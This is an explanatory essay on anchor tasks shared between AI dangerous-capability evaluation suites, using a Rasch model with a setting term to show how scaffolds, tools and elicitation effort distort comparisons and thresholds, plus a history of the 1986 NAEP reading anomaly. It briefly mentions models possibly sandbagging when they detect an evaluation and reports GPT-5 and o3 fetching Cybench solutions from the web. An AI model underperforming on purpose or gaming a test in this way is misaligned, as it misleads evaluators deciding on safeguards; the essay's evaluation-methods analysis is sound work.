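# How position, surrounding tasks, scaffolds and elicitation effort change results on anchor tasks shared between AI evaluation suites

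## What anchor tasks are for and how their setting can differ

An anchor task appears unchanged in two or more test suites so that evaluators can compare results across them. The idea comes from educational testing. Examination bodies issue new forms of a test every year, and the forms differ in difficulty and the test-takers in ability, so raw scores from different years are not directly comparable. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes the standard designs for linking, which means placing results from different tests on one scale. In one of them, the nonequivalent groups with anchor test (NEAT) design, one group takes form X, a different group takes form Y, and both groups also answer a common set of items.

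AI evaluation has a similar problem. Companies that build the most capable models and government bodies like the UK AI Security Institute test these models for capabilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems. Each has its own suite, the whole set of tasks it runs to assess a capability. Many of these tasks stay private because a model might recall the answer to a published task from its training.

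### Ten secret tasks in two private suites

Suppose that developer A runs 80 private cyber tasks and its model solves 60% of them, while developer B runs 120 private tasks and its model solves 40%. These results don't establish that A's model is more dangerous, because A's tasks may be easier. Both the model and the tasks differ between the developers, so the gap could come from either or both. Running a thousand private tasks on each side would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't resolve this ambiguity.

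Something similar happened with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. Its developer's technical report described it as competitive with frontier US models across a range of benchmarks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then ran benchmarks that were not featured in the report, and V4 did worse on some of them, including a cyber benchmark. CAISI had committed to its suite in advance, so it did not choose tests by their results. Both accounts can be accurate because they cover different tasks.

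Suppose a third party writes ten new cyber tasks, keeps them secret, and places all ten in both suites, and that A's model solves three and B's solves six. B's model did better on the only tasks that both attempted, which suggests that easier private tasks contributed a good deal to A's 60%. The ten tasks allow a direct comparison of the models and give a rough measure of how hard the rest of each suite is, which makes the other 200 tasks useful for the comparison too. Because the ten tasks are secret, neither developer can train a model on them or adjust its software to them beforehand.

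With only ten tasks, a gap of three between two models could well be luck. It is about 1.4 standard errors if each model gets one attempt per task and the results are treated as independent draws. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found that roughly ten items were enough for several safety benchmarks, but they had first fitted a statistical model to the answers of 192 language models, and they chose the ten adaptively. Ten new secret tasks would have no earlier answers to fit such a model to.

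This method is common-item linking. The alternative, common-model linking, runs the same models on both sets of tasks. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used it within a single project in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. They split large benchmarks into subsets, estimated item difficulty separately in each, and aligned the subsets using the models that had answered every item. Common-model linking is harder to arrange between rival developers, because someone has to run at least one common model on both private suites.

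Common-item linking assumes that an anchor task is equally hard in both suites. Identical wording does not guarantee this. If something in B's suite makes the ten tasks easier, the calculation overestimates the ability of B's model. Educational testers know this risk well, in particular from the 1986 reading results of the US National Assessment of Educational Progress.

### What can differ around an identical task

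A task's setting is everything about how an evaluator runs it, apart from the task and the model. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an independent preprint, expresses a benchmark result as a function of the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompting or agent protocol, the computing budget, the scoring procedure and the date. Headlines usually include only the model and the benchmark version.

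A single cyber task can illustrate the parts of a setting. The model receives the network address of a small web server with a planted flaw. It has to exploit the flaw to read a hidden string, the flag, which scoring software then checks. Security professionals call this kind of exercise capture the flag. In this example, the third party has put the task, word for word, in both suites.

*Position* is the task's place in a sequence, which might be third at A and last at B. *Context* is the material around the task. At A, the previous task in the same session might have involved the same kind of flaw, so the model can still see a working exploit when it starts, while at B the previous task was about decrypting a file. A context effect is a change in the success rate caused by this material. Position effects are one kind of context effect, since moving a task changes what the model has seen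 before it.

The *scaffold*, which many papers call a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its context and controls when it stops. When a session grows too long, A's scaffold might summarise the early output, whereas B's might delete it, including the server's address. Stopping rules matter too. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two models on two public sets of capture-the-flag tasks, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks that proved much easier). The scaffold included a tool for giving up. On failed attempts, one model typically called it long before reaching its limit, while the other usually continued until it ran out of tokens (the units in which models read and write text). A scaffold without that tool would have kept the first model working.

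*Tool access* means which tools the model may use. A might let the model run commands on an isolated machine, and B might also give it internet access. In transcripts of Cybench runs, CAISI found three instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 getting a solution from the web and one of OpenAI's o3 doing so. A secret task has no published solution, but a model with internet access could still find manuals and known exploits for the server's software.

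*Prompt format* is the wording and layout of what the model reads. A might present the server task with a worked example, and B might present it as a single paragraph without one. Anthropic's older post *Evaluating AI systems* reported that trivial changes to a multiple-choice knowledge test, such as labelling the options (1) instead of (A), could change accuracy by about 5%. This may not hold for agents working at a command line. Seah and colleagues found no significant effect on their cyber tasks when they changed the agent's prompt.

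*Elicitation effort* is the work and computation that goes into getting a model's best performance, including prompt tuning, fine-tuning, token budget and number of attempts. Suppose A allows ten attempts at the server task and counts it as solved if any succeeds, while B allows only one. Seah and colleagues gave two models ten attempts at each of the 79 tasks in Intercode. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 tasks, and the other did so for 39. On those tasks, about half of the benchmark, A would always record a success, while B's result would depend on its single attempt.

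Elicitation effort is also a reason to embed the ten anchor tasks in developers' suites rather than have a third party run them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, so their results may fall short of what the developer could obtain. Embedding lets each developer apply its full effort to the anchors, but two developers may apply very different amounts.

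Whether differences in scaffold and tuning spoil the comparison depends on the question. If a government wants to know what each company's best complete system can do, the scaffold and tuning are part of what it is measuring, but they distort the comparison if it wants to know which underlying model is more capable. For judging how hard the rest of each suite is, the anchors mainly need the same treatment as the other tasks in their suite.

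### How an AI suite differs from a test booklet

A student who reaches question 40 of an exam has been working for an hour, remembers the earlier questions, and may be running out of time. Most of this doesn't apply to a typical AI suite. By default, evaluation software starts each task in a fresh context window (the stretch of text that a model can take into account as it writes), and the model's parameters stay fixed throughout. Nothing from tasks 1 to 39 therefore carries over to task 40, and the evaluator could run the tasks in reverse order, or all at once on separate machines, without changing the model's input on any of them. Fatigue and carry-over occur only if somebody builds them into the suite. The evaluator can also repeat a task ten times without the model getting any practice from it, whereas a student would remember earlier attempts.

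Something that looks like fatigue does occur within a task. In the joint exercise, failed runs with the standard prompt averaged 133 messages, compared with 28 for successful ones, and one model made the identical tool call three or more times in a row in 28.9% of its runs. Because this happens within the anchor task's own run, it would appear in both suites. It would distort a comparison only if the two suites' scaffolds or budgets affected long runs differently.

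The fresh start is a default, however, and it does not shut out everything. The surroundings can still affect a task by these routes:

1. Several tasks share one prompt or session, usually to save money. By the time a model answers the twelfth item it has processed the other items and its own eleven answers. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had small open-weight models grade short texts in batches of 25. Assigning the same texts to new random batches changed 11–22% of decisions on two ambiguous grading tasks, but only 2.9–3.9% on an easy one. Long cyber tasks are much less natural candidates for batching.
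2. All tasks share instructions or worked examples, which the evaluator wrote with the rest of the suite in mind. When Seah and colleagues removed certain tools but left them in the prompt, the agents sometimes kept trying to call them. An anchor could meet the same difficulty in a suite whose standing instructions do not fit it.
3. Memory or files persist between tasks. If the agent keeps a notes file, or the evaluator reuses one virtual machine, a script from task 12 may be lying ready for task 13.
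4. One budget covers many tasks. In the joint exercise one model reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Had all the tasks drawn on a common pool, attempts like these could have left little for an anchor near the end. The loss would have to be large to matter, though, since both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens.
5. The developer has tuned the scaffold to the rest of the suite. If most of A's private tasks involve web servers, A has probably spent months improving its tools for web servers, and the server task profits from that at A and not at B. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post, suggests that developers compare their scaffold with an established baseline where one exists.
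6. The surroundings contain signs that reveal a test, for instance placeholder company names or a telltale file layout. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give as one reason for distrusting benchmark scores that models may sandbag, meaning underperform on purpose, when they detect an evaluation. If A's test environment looks artificial and B's looks like a real company network, the same task could draw different behaviour.

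Giving every task a clean machine, a new session and its own budget prevents problems caused by batching, leftover files and shared budgets. It doesn't remove the effects of standing instructions, a tuned scaffold or telltale signs. Task order is therefore probably less of a concern for AI suites than for student tests, and the scaffold and the effort put into it more of one.

### A proposal without a direct trial

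There appears to be no published case of a developer or institute placing a third party's secret tasks in developers' own suites. The ten-task scheme is a proposal, and evidence about it has to come from related practices.

The joint exercise is the nearest precedent. The UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran Cybench and Intercode from a common baseline of ten samples per task and the same randomness setting, token limit and two basic tools. Each then varied particular parameters while holding the others constant. So several bodies can agree on a setting and document departures from it. But the tasks were public, everyone tested the same two models, and no developer's private suite was included.

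The party that writes the tasks may not control the setting in which they are run. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined the three published joint exercises of the international network of AI safety institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new fraud tasks for the 2025 exercise but had no documented role in running a model on them. A third party that wrote ten tasks and gave them to two developers would be in a similar position, because the developers would decide how to run them.

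In this field, "embedded" also describes evaluators who work inside a company with employee-like access, as in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). In March 2026 a staff member of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. This added no tasks to Anthropic's suite, but someone with such access could at least record the setting in which anchors run. "Anchor set" also has a narrower meaning in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), which uses it for a fixed set of items that defines a difficulty scale for one evaluator's own tests.

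*Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, an online essay, proposes the reverse arrangement, in which companies hand their private evaluations to outside organisations that run them and publish the results. If one organisation ran them all, it could keep the setting constant across companies. With embedding, the developers control the setting and also have the secret tasks on their machines. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that evaluators have reason to protect their own privacy to keep held-out test sets intact. Once a developer has run the ten tasks, its logs contain them, and the third party has to trust that they will not end up in training data before the next comparison.

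## What a shifted anchor does to a comparison

A formula from test theory gives the error in the ten-task comparison when the anchors are easier in one setting than in the other.

### The Rasch formula with a setting term

In 1960 the Danish statistician Georg Rasch proposed a formula in which the log-odds of success on an item equal the test-taker's ability minus the item's difficulty. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, measured in logits. A success rate of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, or 0 logits, and 73% is odds of 2.7 to 1, or 1 logit. So a model whose ability is 1 logit above a task's difficulty solves that task 73% of the time.

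Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, applied this formula to coding agents and split an agent's ability into one term for the language model and one for the scaffold. The same step works for the setting as a whole:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta + s - b$$

Here $P$ is the probability of success, $\theta$ the model's ability and $b$ the task's difficulty. The new term $s$ is the setting shift, the number of logits that the setting adds to the log-odds, and it is negative if the setting lowers the chance of success. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater’s Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) uses a similar formula for exams marked by people, with terms for student ability, item difficulty and rater severity. A lenient rater affects the result in the same way as a helpful scaffold.

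The formula depends on two assumptions. *Invariance* means that a task has the same difficulty wherever it appears, and that a setting adds the same number of logits for every task and model. *Local independence* means that once ability, setting and difficulty are fixed, success on one task does not help predict success on another. Local independence fails if a script left over from task 12 helps with task 13, or if a broken tool ruins five anchors at once.

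Testing programmes try to achieve invariance by keeping conditions equal. Moses lists instructions, layout, timing, scoring procedures and permitted aids among the conditions two forms should share, but notes that discussions of such requirements treat them as aspirations. With an anchor design, part of the assumption also cannot be checked directly, because it concerns how each group would have done on the form it did not take.

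### Why the results cannot separate model from setting

In the running example, A's model solved three of the ten anchors and B's solved six. Take these rates at face value for the moment and suppose that all ten anchors are equally difficult. A rate of 30% is −0.85 logits and a rate of 60% is 0.41 logits, which gives two equations:

$$\theta_A + s_A - b = -0.85, \qquad \theta_B + s_B - b = 0.41$$

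Subtracting the first from the second removes the difficulty of the anchors and leaves

$$(\theta_B + s_B) - (\theta_A + s_A) = 1.25$$

B's model may be about 1.25 logits more able than A's, with equally helpful settings, or the two models may be equally able and B's setting about 1.25 logits more helpful. Any split between these fits the results equally well, because adding a number to the ability $\theta_B$ and subtracting it from the setting effect $s_B$ leaves every prediction unchanged. More anchors wouldn't help, because every result from B, including those on its private tasks, depends on $\theta_B$ and $s_B$ only through their sum.

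People who analyse judges' ratings know this problem well. In an example from Winsteps' *Subset reconnection*, a help page for Rasch software, pairs of judges rate non-overlapping groups of scientists. Betty gets the highest score, but the ratings do not show whether she was the most able or had the most lenient judges. According to Winsteps' *Subset detection = Yes*, infinitely many sets of estimates fit such data equally well, and comparing raw scores does not avoid the problem because it assumes that all judges are equally severe. Likewise, reading "six against three" as a comparison of two models assumes that $s_A$ equals $s_B$.

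An analyst can compare the groups by adding an assumption from outside the data. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* suggests setting the groups' average ability equal if examinees were assigned to judges at random. AI models aren't assigned to developers at random, so that assumption isn't justified here.

Ge and colleagues could estimate separate terms for models and scaffolds because many of the same models and scaffolds appear in several combinations on public leaderboards. When two developers each test only their own model in their own setting, their results have no such overlap (a later section covers designs that do). This situation is common in research on agents. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) notes that studies rarely answer directly how much of a gain comes from the scaffold and how much from the model.

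### Shared shifts and anchor-only shifts

Whether a setting shift also spoils the anchors' use as a measure of how hard the private tasks are depends on which tasks it touches. Let B's setting add $s_a$ logits on the anchors and $s_p$ logits on B's private tasks, with difficulties $b_a$ and $b_p$. The log-odds of success are then

$$L_a = \theta_B + s_a - b_a, \qquad L_p = \theta_B + s_p - b_p$$

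An analyst who knows nothing of the shifts estimates the ability of B's model as $L_a + b_a$ and the difficulty of B's private tasks as $b_a + L_a - L_p$. Substituting the two expressions above gives what these estimates really contain:

$$\text{estimated ability} = \theta_B + s_a, \qquad \text{estimated difficulty} = b_p + (s_a - s_p)$$

If the setting adds the same $s$ to anchors and private tasks, the difference $s_a - s_p$ is zero and the private tasks get their correct difficulty. The ability estimate is then $\theta_B + s$, which is the ability of the model together with its scaffold and the rest of the setting.

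Now suppose the setting raises the model's log-odds of success by $d$ on the anchors but has no effect on the private tasks. The model's estimated ability is then $\theta_B + d$ and the estimated difficulty of a private task is $b_p + d$, so both estimates are $d$ logits too high.

In the running example, A's model solved 60% of A's private tasks and 30% of the anchors, so A's private tasks are 1.25 logits easier than the anchors. B's model solved 40% of B's private tasks and 60% of the anchors, so B's private tasks are 0.81 logits harder than the anchors. B's private tasks are therefore 2.06 logits harder than A's. If both shifts are of the shared kind, B's system would solve about 84% of A's private tasks. But if 0.5 logits of B's performance on the anchors came from an anchor-only shift, the true gap is 0.75 logits between the systems and 1.56 logits between the private tasks, and B's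 system would solve about 76% of A's private tasks.

This error can't be detected from B's own results, because the prediction for B's private tasks is estimated ability minus estimated difficulty, and $d$ cancels: $(\theta_B + d) - (b_p + d) = \theta_B - b_p$. The shifted estimates fit B's data as well as the correct ones would, and mislead only when someone applies them to A's suite.

In human testing, the shift can fall on the anchor or on the rest of the test. When the anchor is a separate section that doesn't count towards the score, Moses advises disguising it, since test-takers who recognise it may try less hard there than on the rest, and the equating will then almost certainly be biased. That is an anchor-only shift with a negative $d$. A shift on the rest of the test can affect the link in the same way. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) reports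 evidence that scores in Kentucky and North Carolina rose somewhat more on the state's own test than on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). It suggests that teaching had moved towards the content of the state test, which in effect made that test easier for each new cohort, while NAEP stayed equally hard. Similarly, a developer who has tuned a scaffold to its private tasks for months has an $s_p$ greater than its $s_a$, so the anchors will make its private tasks look easier than another developer would find them.

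The usual safeguard is to screen the anchors for items that behave differently in the two groups. Screening can detect a single anchor that becomes 2 logits easier in B's suite, because it stands out against the other nine. It detects nothing if all ten become 0.5 logits easier, because the differences among them don't change. Bechger and Maris explain in a paper on such screening tests that responses identify only the relative difficulties of pairs of items, not the difficulty of one item by itself.

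### How much a shift matters

A shift adds to the log-odds, so it multiplies the odds. A shift of half a logit multiplies the odds by 1.65. The resulting change in the success rate depends on the starting rate.

| Success rate without the shift | With 0.25 logits | With 0.5 logits | With 0.8 logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| 20% | 24% | 29% | 36% |
| 50% | 56% | 62% | 69% |
| 80% | 84% | 87% | 90% |
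| 95% | 96% | 97% | 98% |

A setting can shift each of the ten anchors by a different amount. For example, B's tools might suit one anchor, while a standing instruction might not fit another. If the shifts are independent from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.8 logits (an illustrative value), their average over ten anchors has a standard deviation of $0.8/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.25. The comparison uses one such average from each suite, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.36.

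Averaging over ten anchors does not reduce a shift they all share. If the shared part has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits and the independent part 0.8, the error in one suite with $n$ anchors is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.8^2/n}$, which is 0.56 logits with ten anchors and 0.51 with a hundred. Writing ninety more secret tasks would be expensive and would barely reduce the error.

Some evidence suggests that settings affect tasks unevenly. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed about 30,000 runs on nine agent benchmarks and estimated an 84% probability that scaffolds differ more than models do in which tasks they help with. A scaffold can therefore change which tasks an agent solves while barely changing its total score on a benchmark of 300 tasks, but the same effect can noticeably change its score on ten anchors.

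Chance variation between attempts adds further error. With one attempt per task, it gives the gap between A and B a standard error of about 0.94 logits, well above the 0.36 that comes from uneven shifts. Ten attempts at each anchor would cut the 0.94 to about 0.3. Uneven shifts would then be the larger source of error, and more attempts would not reduce that error.

### Near a capability threshold

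A shift of half a logit is harmless when one system is clearly stronger than another, but it matters when deciding whether a model has reached a fixed capability level that triggers stricter safeguards. For example, suppose the safeguards apply once a model solves half of a set of reference tasks. A model that would normally solve 60% of them would solve only 48% in a setting that lowers its performance by 0.5 logits, so the safeguards would not apply.

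Anchors could also be used to translate a threshold from one suite to another. Suppose A's safeguards apply when a model scores 60% on A's private tasks, and a regulator wants the equivalent score on B's. B's private tasks appear 2.06 logits harder, so the equivalent is about 16%. If B's setting made the anchors 0.5 logits easier, the correct figure is 24%, and the 16% rule would apply safeguards too early. If it made the anchors 0.5 logits harder, the correct figure is 10%, and a model scoring 13% would pass as safe when it should have triggered the safeguards. In a test of dangerous capabilities, missing such a model is usually the worse error, so a setting that makes the anchors harder deserves at least as much suspicion as one that makes them easier.

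Percentages can hide shifts at the low end, where many dangerous-capability results lie. A rise from 5% to 8% and a rise from 50% to 62% are both half a logit, but the first looks negligible in percentage points. An evaluator who tests whether the setting affects results on very hard tasks and sees a three-point change may wrongly conclude that it doesn't. With ten such tasks, the change would be hard to detect anyway, because the expected number of successes rises only from 0.5 to 0.8.

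Threshold results are also more sensitive to shifts than rankings are. If several models run in the same scaffold and it adds 0.5 logits to each, their order stays the same, but they all move relative to a fixed threshold. Consistent with this, Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark they examined. In the ten-task scheme, scaffold effects can change the ranking too, because A's model and B's model run in different scaffolds.

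### When a setting helps one model more than another

So far we have assumed that each setting shifts every model's results by the same amount. If that were true, an evaluator who learned the size of the shift could subtract it. The rater formula mentioned earlier rests on the same assumption, so better students are more likely to pass whether the rater is harsh or lenient.

The assumption fails if a scaffold suits some models better than others. The formula then needs a term for each pairing of a model $m$ with a setting $k$, which statisticians call an interaction:

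$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_m + s_k + \gamma_{mk} - b$$

Suppose an outside model does 0.5 logits better in B's setting than in A's, while B's own model, which was trained with B's scaffold, does 1.0 logit better. Subtracting 0.5 from B's result then leaves B's model looking 0.5 logits stronger than it does in A's setting. A's model, which has never used B's tools, may gain nothing from them. In that case, if A's model leads by 0.3 logits when both run in A's setting, B's model leads by 0.7 when both run in B's. Both results are correct, and which model is more capable depends on the setting.

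It is not yet known whether interactions of this size are common. Ge and colleagues left them out, adding model ability to scaffold ability, and still predicted the results of unseen model and scaffold combinations well. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, their predictions scored 0.930 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A fit to all the results, with a separate ability for each combination, scored 0.949. Guessing from each task's average solve rate already scored 0.852, so the 0.930 is less impressive than it sounds. They also warn that simple addition may stop working as developers train models alongside specialised scaffolds. This is most likely to happen when two frontier developers each test their own models in their own scaffolds.

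Other results suggest that a scaffold's effect depends considerably on the model. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on medical tasks. The model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between the two for another 12%, and differences between reruns for 18%. Evaluators also cannot infer the right correction from a model's general strength. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but found that on harder questions the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds.

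In the formula that Hardy and colleagues use for the reliability of a model ranking, the variance from model-by-scaffold interaction is divided by the number of scaffolds, so adding tasks does not reduce it. They estimated that unlimited extra tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web, the estimated rise was from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, already had a reliability of 0.935 or higher on all nine benchmarks. The estimates for models alone are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds, but two developers with one scaffold each would have even less data for such an estimate.

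## The 1986 NAEP reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests national samples of American students at ages 9, 13 and 17 to compare each generation with earlier ones. In 1986 it reused reading questions from its 1984 assessment in different booklets, and at two of the three ages the results fell so far that NAEP's staff did not believe them. Inquiries into the drop lasted until 1990 and included an experiment that gave both versions of the test to students in the same year.

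### How the two assessments shared questions

In the 1970s NAEP reported the percentage of students who answered each question correctly. According to Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, this made trends hard to follow because NAEP released some of its questions after every assessment and wrote new ones. A group's average on one assessment therefore came from a different set of questions than its average on the next.

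The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a private testing organisation, took over the assessment in 1983. It introduced scales from 0 to 500 and calculated the scores with item response theory, the family of models that includes the Rasch formula. NAEP could now replace some questions each time, as long as the ones it kept, its anchors, stayed as hard as before.

NAEP didn't need a score for each student, so no student had to answer every question. ETS grouped the questions into blocks and put two or three blocks in each booklet. Across the booklets, every block appeared at the beginning, in the middle and at the end, and every pair of blocks appeared together at least once. Staff stacked the booklets in rotation before handing them out, so each block went to a similar sample of students.

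This design spreads position effects evenly over the blocks within one year, but it doesn't protect a comparison between two years if the booklets change in between. A reading block that followed another reading block in 1984 might follow a science block in 1986, and balancing the 1986 booklets among themselves would not remove that difference.

### What changed in 1986

ETS changed a good deal between the two assessments:

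- The range of subjects grew. Messick (1985), in *The 1986 NAEP Design*, an ETS memorandum, lists reading, mathematics, science and computer competence. Some booklets mixed subjects, which left fewer questions per subject for each student.
- The shared reading questions moved to new places in the booklets and had new neighbours.
- Testing moved from three points in the school year to a single period in the spring for all ages. A review panel later found that the 1986 date was 22 days earlier than the 1984 one.
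- Students had to answer more background questions, which ask about the students themselves.
- The definition of age eligibility changed, and NAEP sampled grades 3, 7 and 11 instead of 4, 8 and 12.

Time pressure may also have mattered. *Context Effects*, a page of NAEP's technical documentation, draws a lesson from the anomaly about both the material around a question and "speededness", the degree to which a time limit affects results.

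Most of these are changes of setting in the sense used so far, but the changes to age and grade can alter which students take the test.

### Steep falls at ages 9 and 17

The 1986 results, which NAEP compiled in 1987, showed that the scores of 17-year-olds had dropped sharply since 1984. The scores of 9-year-olds had fallen less, and those of 13-year-olds had risen slightly. Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, quoted NAEP's executive director, Archie Lapointe, as saying that if the drops were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem".

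Lapointe had other reasons for doubt. The 13-year-olds' reading scores looked normal, as did the results in other subjects. NAEP staff also checked with test publishers and state officials, whose own reading tests showed no similar decline.

Normal results in other subjects suggest that NAEP had not drawn a weaker sample of students, but they don't show whether the reading test was faulty or reading had really declined. The publishers' tests are a poor guide to national trends. Stedman (2009), in *The NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment*, points out that publishers usually linked new versions to old ones through samples that did not represent the country, and that teaching to the test also distorted the results. Still, if reading had collapsed, it would have been strange for only NAEP to show it.

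A fairly small setting shift can seriously distort a trend like this one, because real changes in the national averages are small. According to Stedman, the average reading score of 17-year-olds was the same in 2004 as in 1971. He also reports that a decline of 6 scale points in mathematics at age 17 corresponded to a drop of 3 percentage points in correct answers, which is about 0.12 logits near a success rate of 50%. A shift a quarter the size of the half-logit shift in the previous section could therefore create or hide the kind of change that NAEP is meant to detect.

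### Explanations that failed

NAEP's staff looked at statistical procedures, sampling and question types. They also considered the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a testing day and might have upset some students. Lapointe called all of these "blind alleys".

*The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988), the ETS report on the search, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control "beyond any reasonable doubt". One or more of the changes in the assessment might have caused the declines, but ETS could not estimate their effect from the data it had.

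ETS had the same problem that arises in the ten-task comparison. The 1984 and 1986 students had each taken only their own year's version of the test, so even with a sample of about 100,000, ETS could not separate a change in the students from a change in the setting.

### The Haertel panel and Chall's dissent

The US Education Department was not satisfied with NAEP's efforts and in December 1987 appointed a 15-member panel under Edward Haertel of Stanford University. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that the majority agreed with ETS that achievement had not really dropped, but criticised ETS for looking only at averages. The gap between low-scoring and high-scoring students was much wider in 1986 than in 1984. The panel suggested that the earlier date and the extra background questions had hurt the weaker students and so lowered the average.

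If that is right, the setting did not shift every student's score by the same amount. Adding a constant to all the 1986 scores would then correct the average but leave strong students' scores too high and weak students' scores too low.

The change in testing date seems too small to explain the drop on its own. Twenty-two days is about a twelfth of a nine-month school year, and losing three weeks of learning is unlikely to produce a drop that experts found unbelievable. Unless their testing dates differed, 13-year-olds were also affected by the change, yet their scores did not fall. It is more plausible that the extra background questions affected some students more than others, since they take time and attention that a slow reader may not have to spare, but the panel offered this only as a possibility.

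The panel also suspected that the 1984 results had been unusually high. States had introduced stiffer graduation requirements and minimum-competency tests in 1983, which may have temporarily raised the dropout rate. With fewer weak students left in school, the 17-year-olds' average score would have risen. This would explain part of the fall at age 17, but not at other ages, without any fault in the 1986 test.

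Jeanne Chall, the director of Harvard's reading laboratory, dissented in a separate paper. She argued that the declines were real and came from changes in curriculum and teaching, such as the move away from phonics (teaching children to connect letters with sounds) in the early grades, which may have harmed low-achieving 9-year-olds. If weak readers depend most on phonics, her explanation would account for the wider spread of scores as well as the lower average.

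The majority replied that curriculum changes could not explain such a large decline. Haertel accepted that there might be reasons to expect some decline, but said that curriculum changes "just don't happen that fast." Two years is a short time for a change in early teaching to affect national scores. The explanation fits the 17-year-olds even less well, because they had the largest fall but had learned to read about a decade earlier. Neither side could settle the question with the 1984 and 1986 data, because a real decline among weak readers would produce the same results as a test that had become harder for them.

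### Both versions in the same year

NAEP had meanwhile arranged to give the 1984 test to one sample of students in 1988 and the 1986 test to another. If the two samples have the same average ability, any difference between their results comes from the tests and not from the students. This is common-population linking, the human counterpart of running the same model on both suites.

Some invented scores show how the correction works:

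| | 1984 students | 1986 students | 1988 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 version | 250 | | 250 |
| 1986 version | | 240 | 243 |

Before correction, scores fell 10 points from 1984 to 1986. In 1988, equivalent students scored 7 points lower on the 1986 version than on the 1984 version, so the change of version accounts for 7 of the 10 points and the other 3 are a real decline. Comparing years within each version gives the same result. Students in 1988 did as well as those in 1984 on the 1984 version and 3 points better than those in 1986 on the 1986 version, which implies a 3-point decline from 1984 to 1986.

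The results appeared in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990). According to the summary in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), average reading proficiency declined slightly between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages and was back at its 1984 level in 1988. The large declines first seen in 1987 probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick, an editor of the report, also wrote a separate article on the subject, *Effects of Item Order and Context on Estimation of NAEP Reading Proficiency* (1991).

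This is strong evidence against a large real decline. For Chall's explanation to hold, reading ability would have to have collapsed within two years and recovered within the next two, and the majority's objection about the speed of curriculum change applies to the recovery as well. A small decline in 1986 is still possible, so Chall may have been right that reading got worse, but by much less than she thought.

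The correction turned a slight apparent improvement at age 13 into a slight apparent decline. If we take both estimates at face value, the 1986 version was a little easier for 13-year-olds and harder for the other two ages. In that case, the normal-looking result that Lapointe used to check the others was itself slightly wrong. Nobody had investigated it because a slight improvement was believable. If the shifts at ages 9 and 17 had been equally small, NAEP would probably have published them as real trends.

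The experiment compared two complete versions of a test. It could show that the versions gave different results, but not how much of the difference came from a question's position, the questions before it, or the time available. Separating these effects would have required more versions that changed one thing at a time. The experiment also could not recreate conditions outside the booklets. If both samples took the test on the same dates in 1988, it provided no information about the effect of the 22 days, and it could not include the students who had dropped out before the 1984 assessment.

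The correction makes the trend less precise. If each of the four averages in the invented example has a standard error of 1 point, the uncorrected fall has a standard error of 1.4 points and the corrected fall has one of 2.0 points, so a real decline of 3 points would be hard to tell from chance. The correction also assumes that the versions differed by as much in 1986 as they did in 1988.

The report described the results as "not fully understood". The remaining slight decline at all three ages might be real, or might come from the earlier date or something else that the experiment did not vary. NAEP again left 1986 out of its published reading trend. According to Rothman, it had released the 1986 results in 1988 without comparing them with earlier years, although Haertel later said it never reported them. Haertel wrote in 2016 that the reasons for the anomaly may never be fully understood,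 and that much of the problem had been attributed to changes in where questions appeared and how they interacted.

### "When measuring change, do not change the measure"

The 1990 report ended with this rule and recommended that NAEP use new questions for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. The National Academies' *Setting New Standards* (2017) credits the rule to Albert Beaton, the 1990 report's other editor, and calls it a guiding rule for NAEP. The anomaly supports reading the word "measure" broadly, because the comparison failed when the booklets and testing conditions changed, even though NAEP had kept the wording of the shared questions.

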